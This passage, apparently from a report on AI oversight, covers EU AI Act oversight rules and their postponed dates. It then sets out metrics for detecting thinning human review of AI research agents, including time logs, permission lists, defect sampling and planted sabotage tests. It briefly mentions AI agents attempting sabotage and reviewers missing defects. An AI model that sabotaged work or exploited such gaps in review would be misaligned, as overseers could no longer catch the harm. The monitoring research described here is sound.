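Neither article sets a ratio of people to agents or a minimum review time. The only number in Article 14 is the requirement that at least two people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. There are possible exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum. A company that doubled its agents without adding staff might still break the law, but a regulator would have to show that its oversight was no longer effective.

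These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Technical standards could eventually be more specific about staffing or testing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has come out. The others are still in development.

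### Metrics that would reveal thinning

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies that automate AI research. Several would show whether oversight was thinning, especially in combination.

The most direct proposed measure of human attention is a log of how researchers spend their time, which software would collect automatically. To detect thinning, the company would have to divide the logged hours by the number of actions. Even then, the log wouldn't show how hard people were concentrating, and employees may object to the tracking.

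A list of what agents may do without approval would show another way oversight can thin. If the list grew from editing test code to changing live systems, people would review less of the important work, even if total review hours stayed the same. Chan and colleagues caution that written permissions may not match practice, because managers grant exceptions and reviewers approve without looking. Their survey of high-stakes decisions could help, since it covers the oversight people exercised over the AI's part in each decision.

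To see whether thinning does harm, a company needs to know which defects review missed. Chan and colleagues suggest randomly sampling agents' work and recording what review each item received, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. If people found a growing share of serious defects only after the code was in use, review would probably be catching less. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work is harder, because companies tend to review the riskiest items most closely. The records also omit defects nobody has found.

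Planted sabotage tests fill part of that gap. A company could repeat them as its fleet grew and compare the change in the miss rate with the growth in actions. Counts of real sabotage attempts are harder to interpret, for the same reason that OpenAI's flag counts are.

Outsiders could make a cruder estimate from the number of researchers at a company and the computing power its own agents use. If computing power grew much faster than the number of researchers, each researcher would probably have more agent work to oversee. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start to estimate both figures from public sources.

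They consider the time logs, permission lists and decision surveys the easiest for companies to start with, and the defect records the hardest. The first three mostly measure how much oversight people provide, while the defect records come closest to measuring how much harm gets past it. A company that started with the easy metrics could detect thinning early, but would need defect records or planted tests to learn whether the thinning let more harm through.
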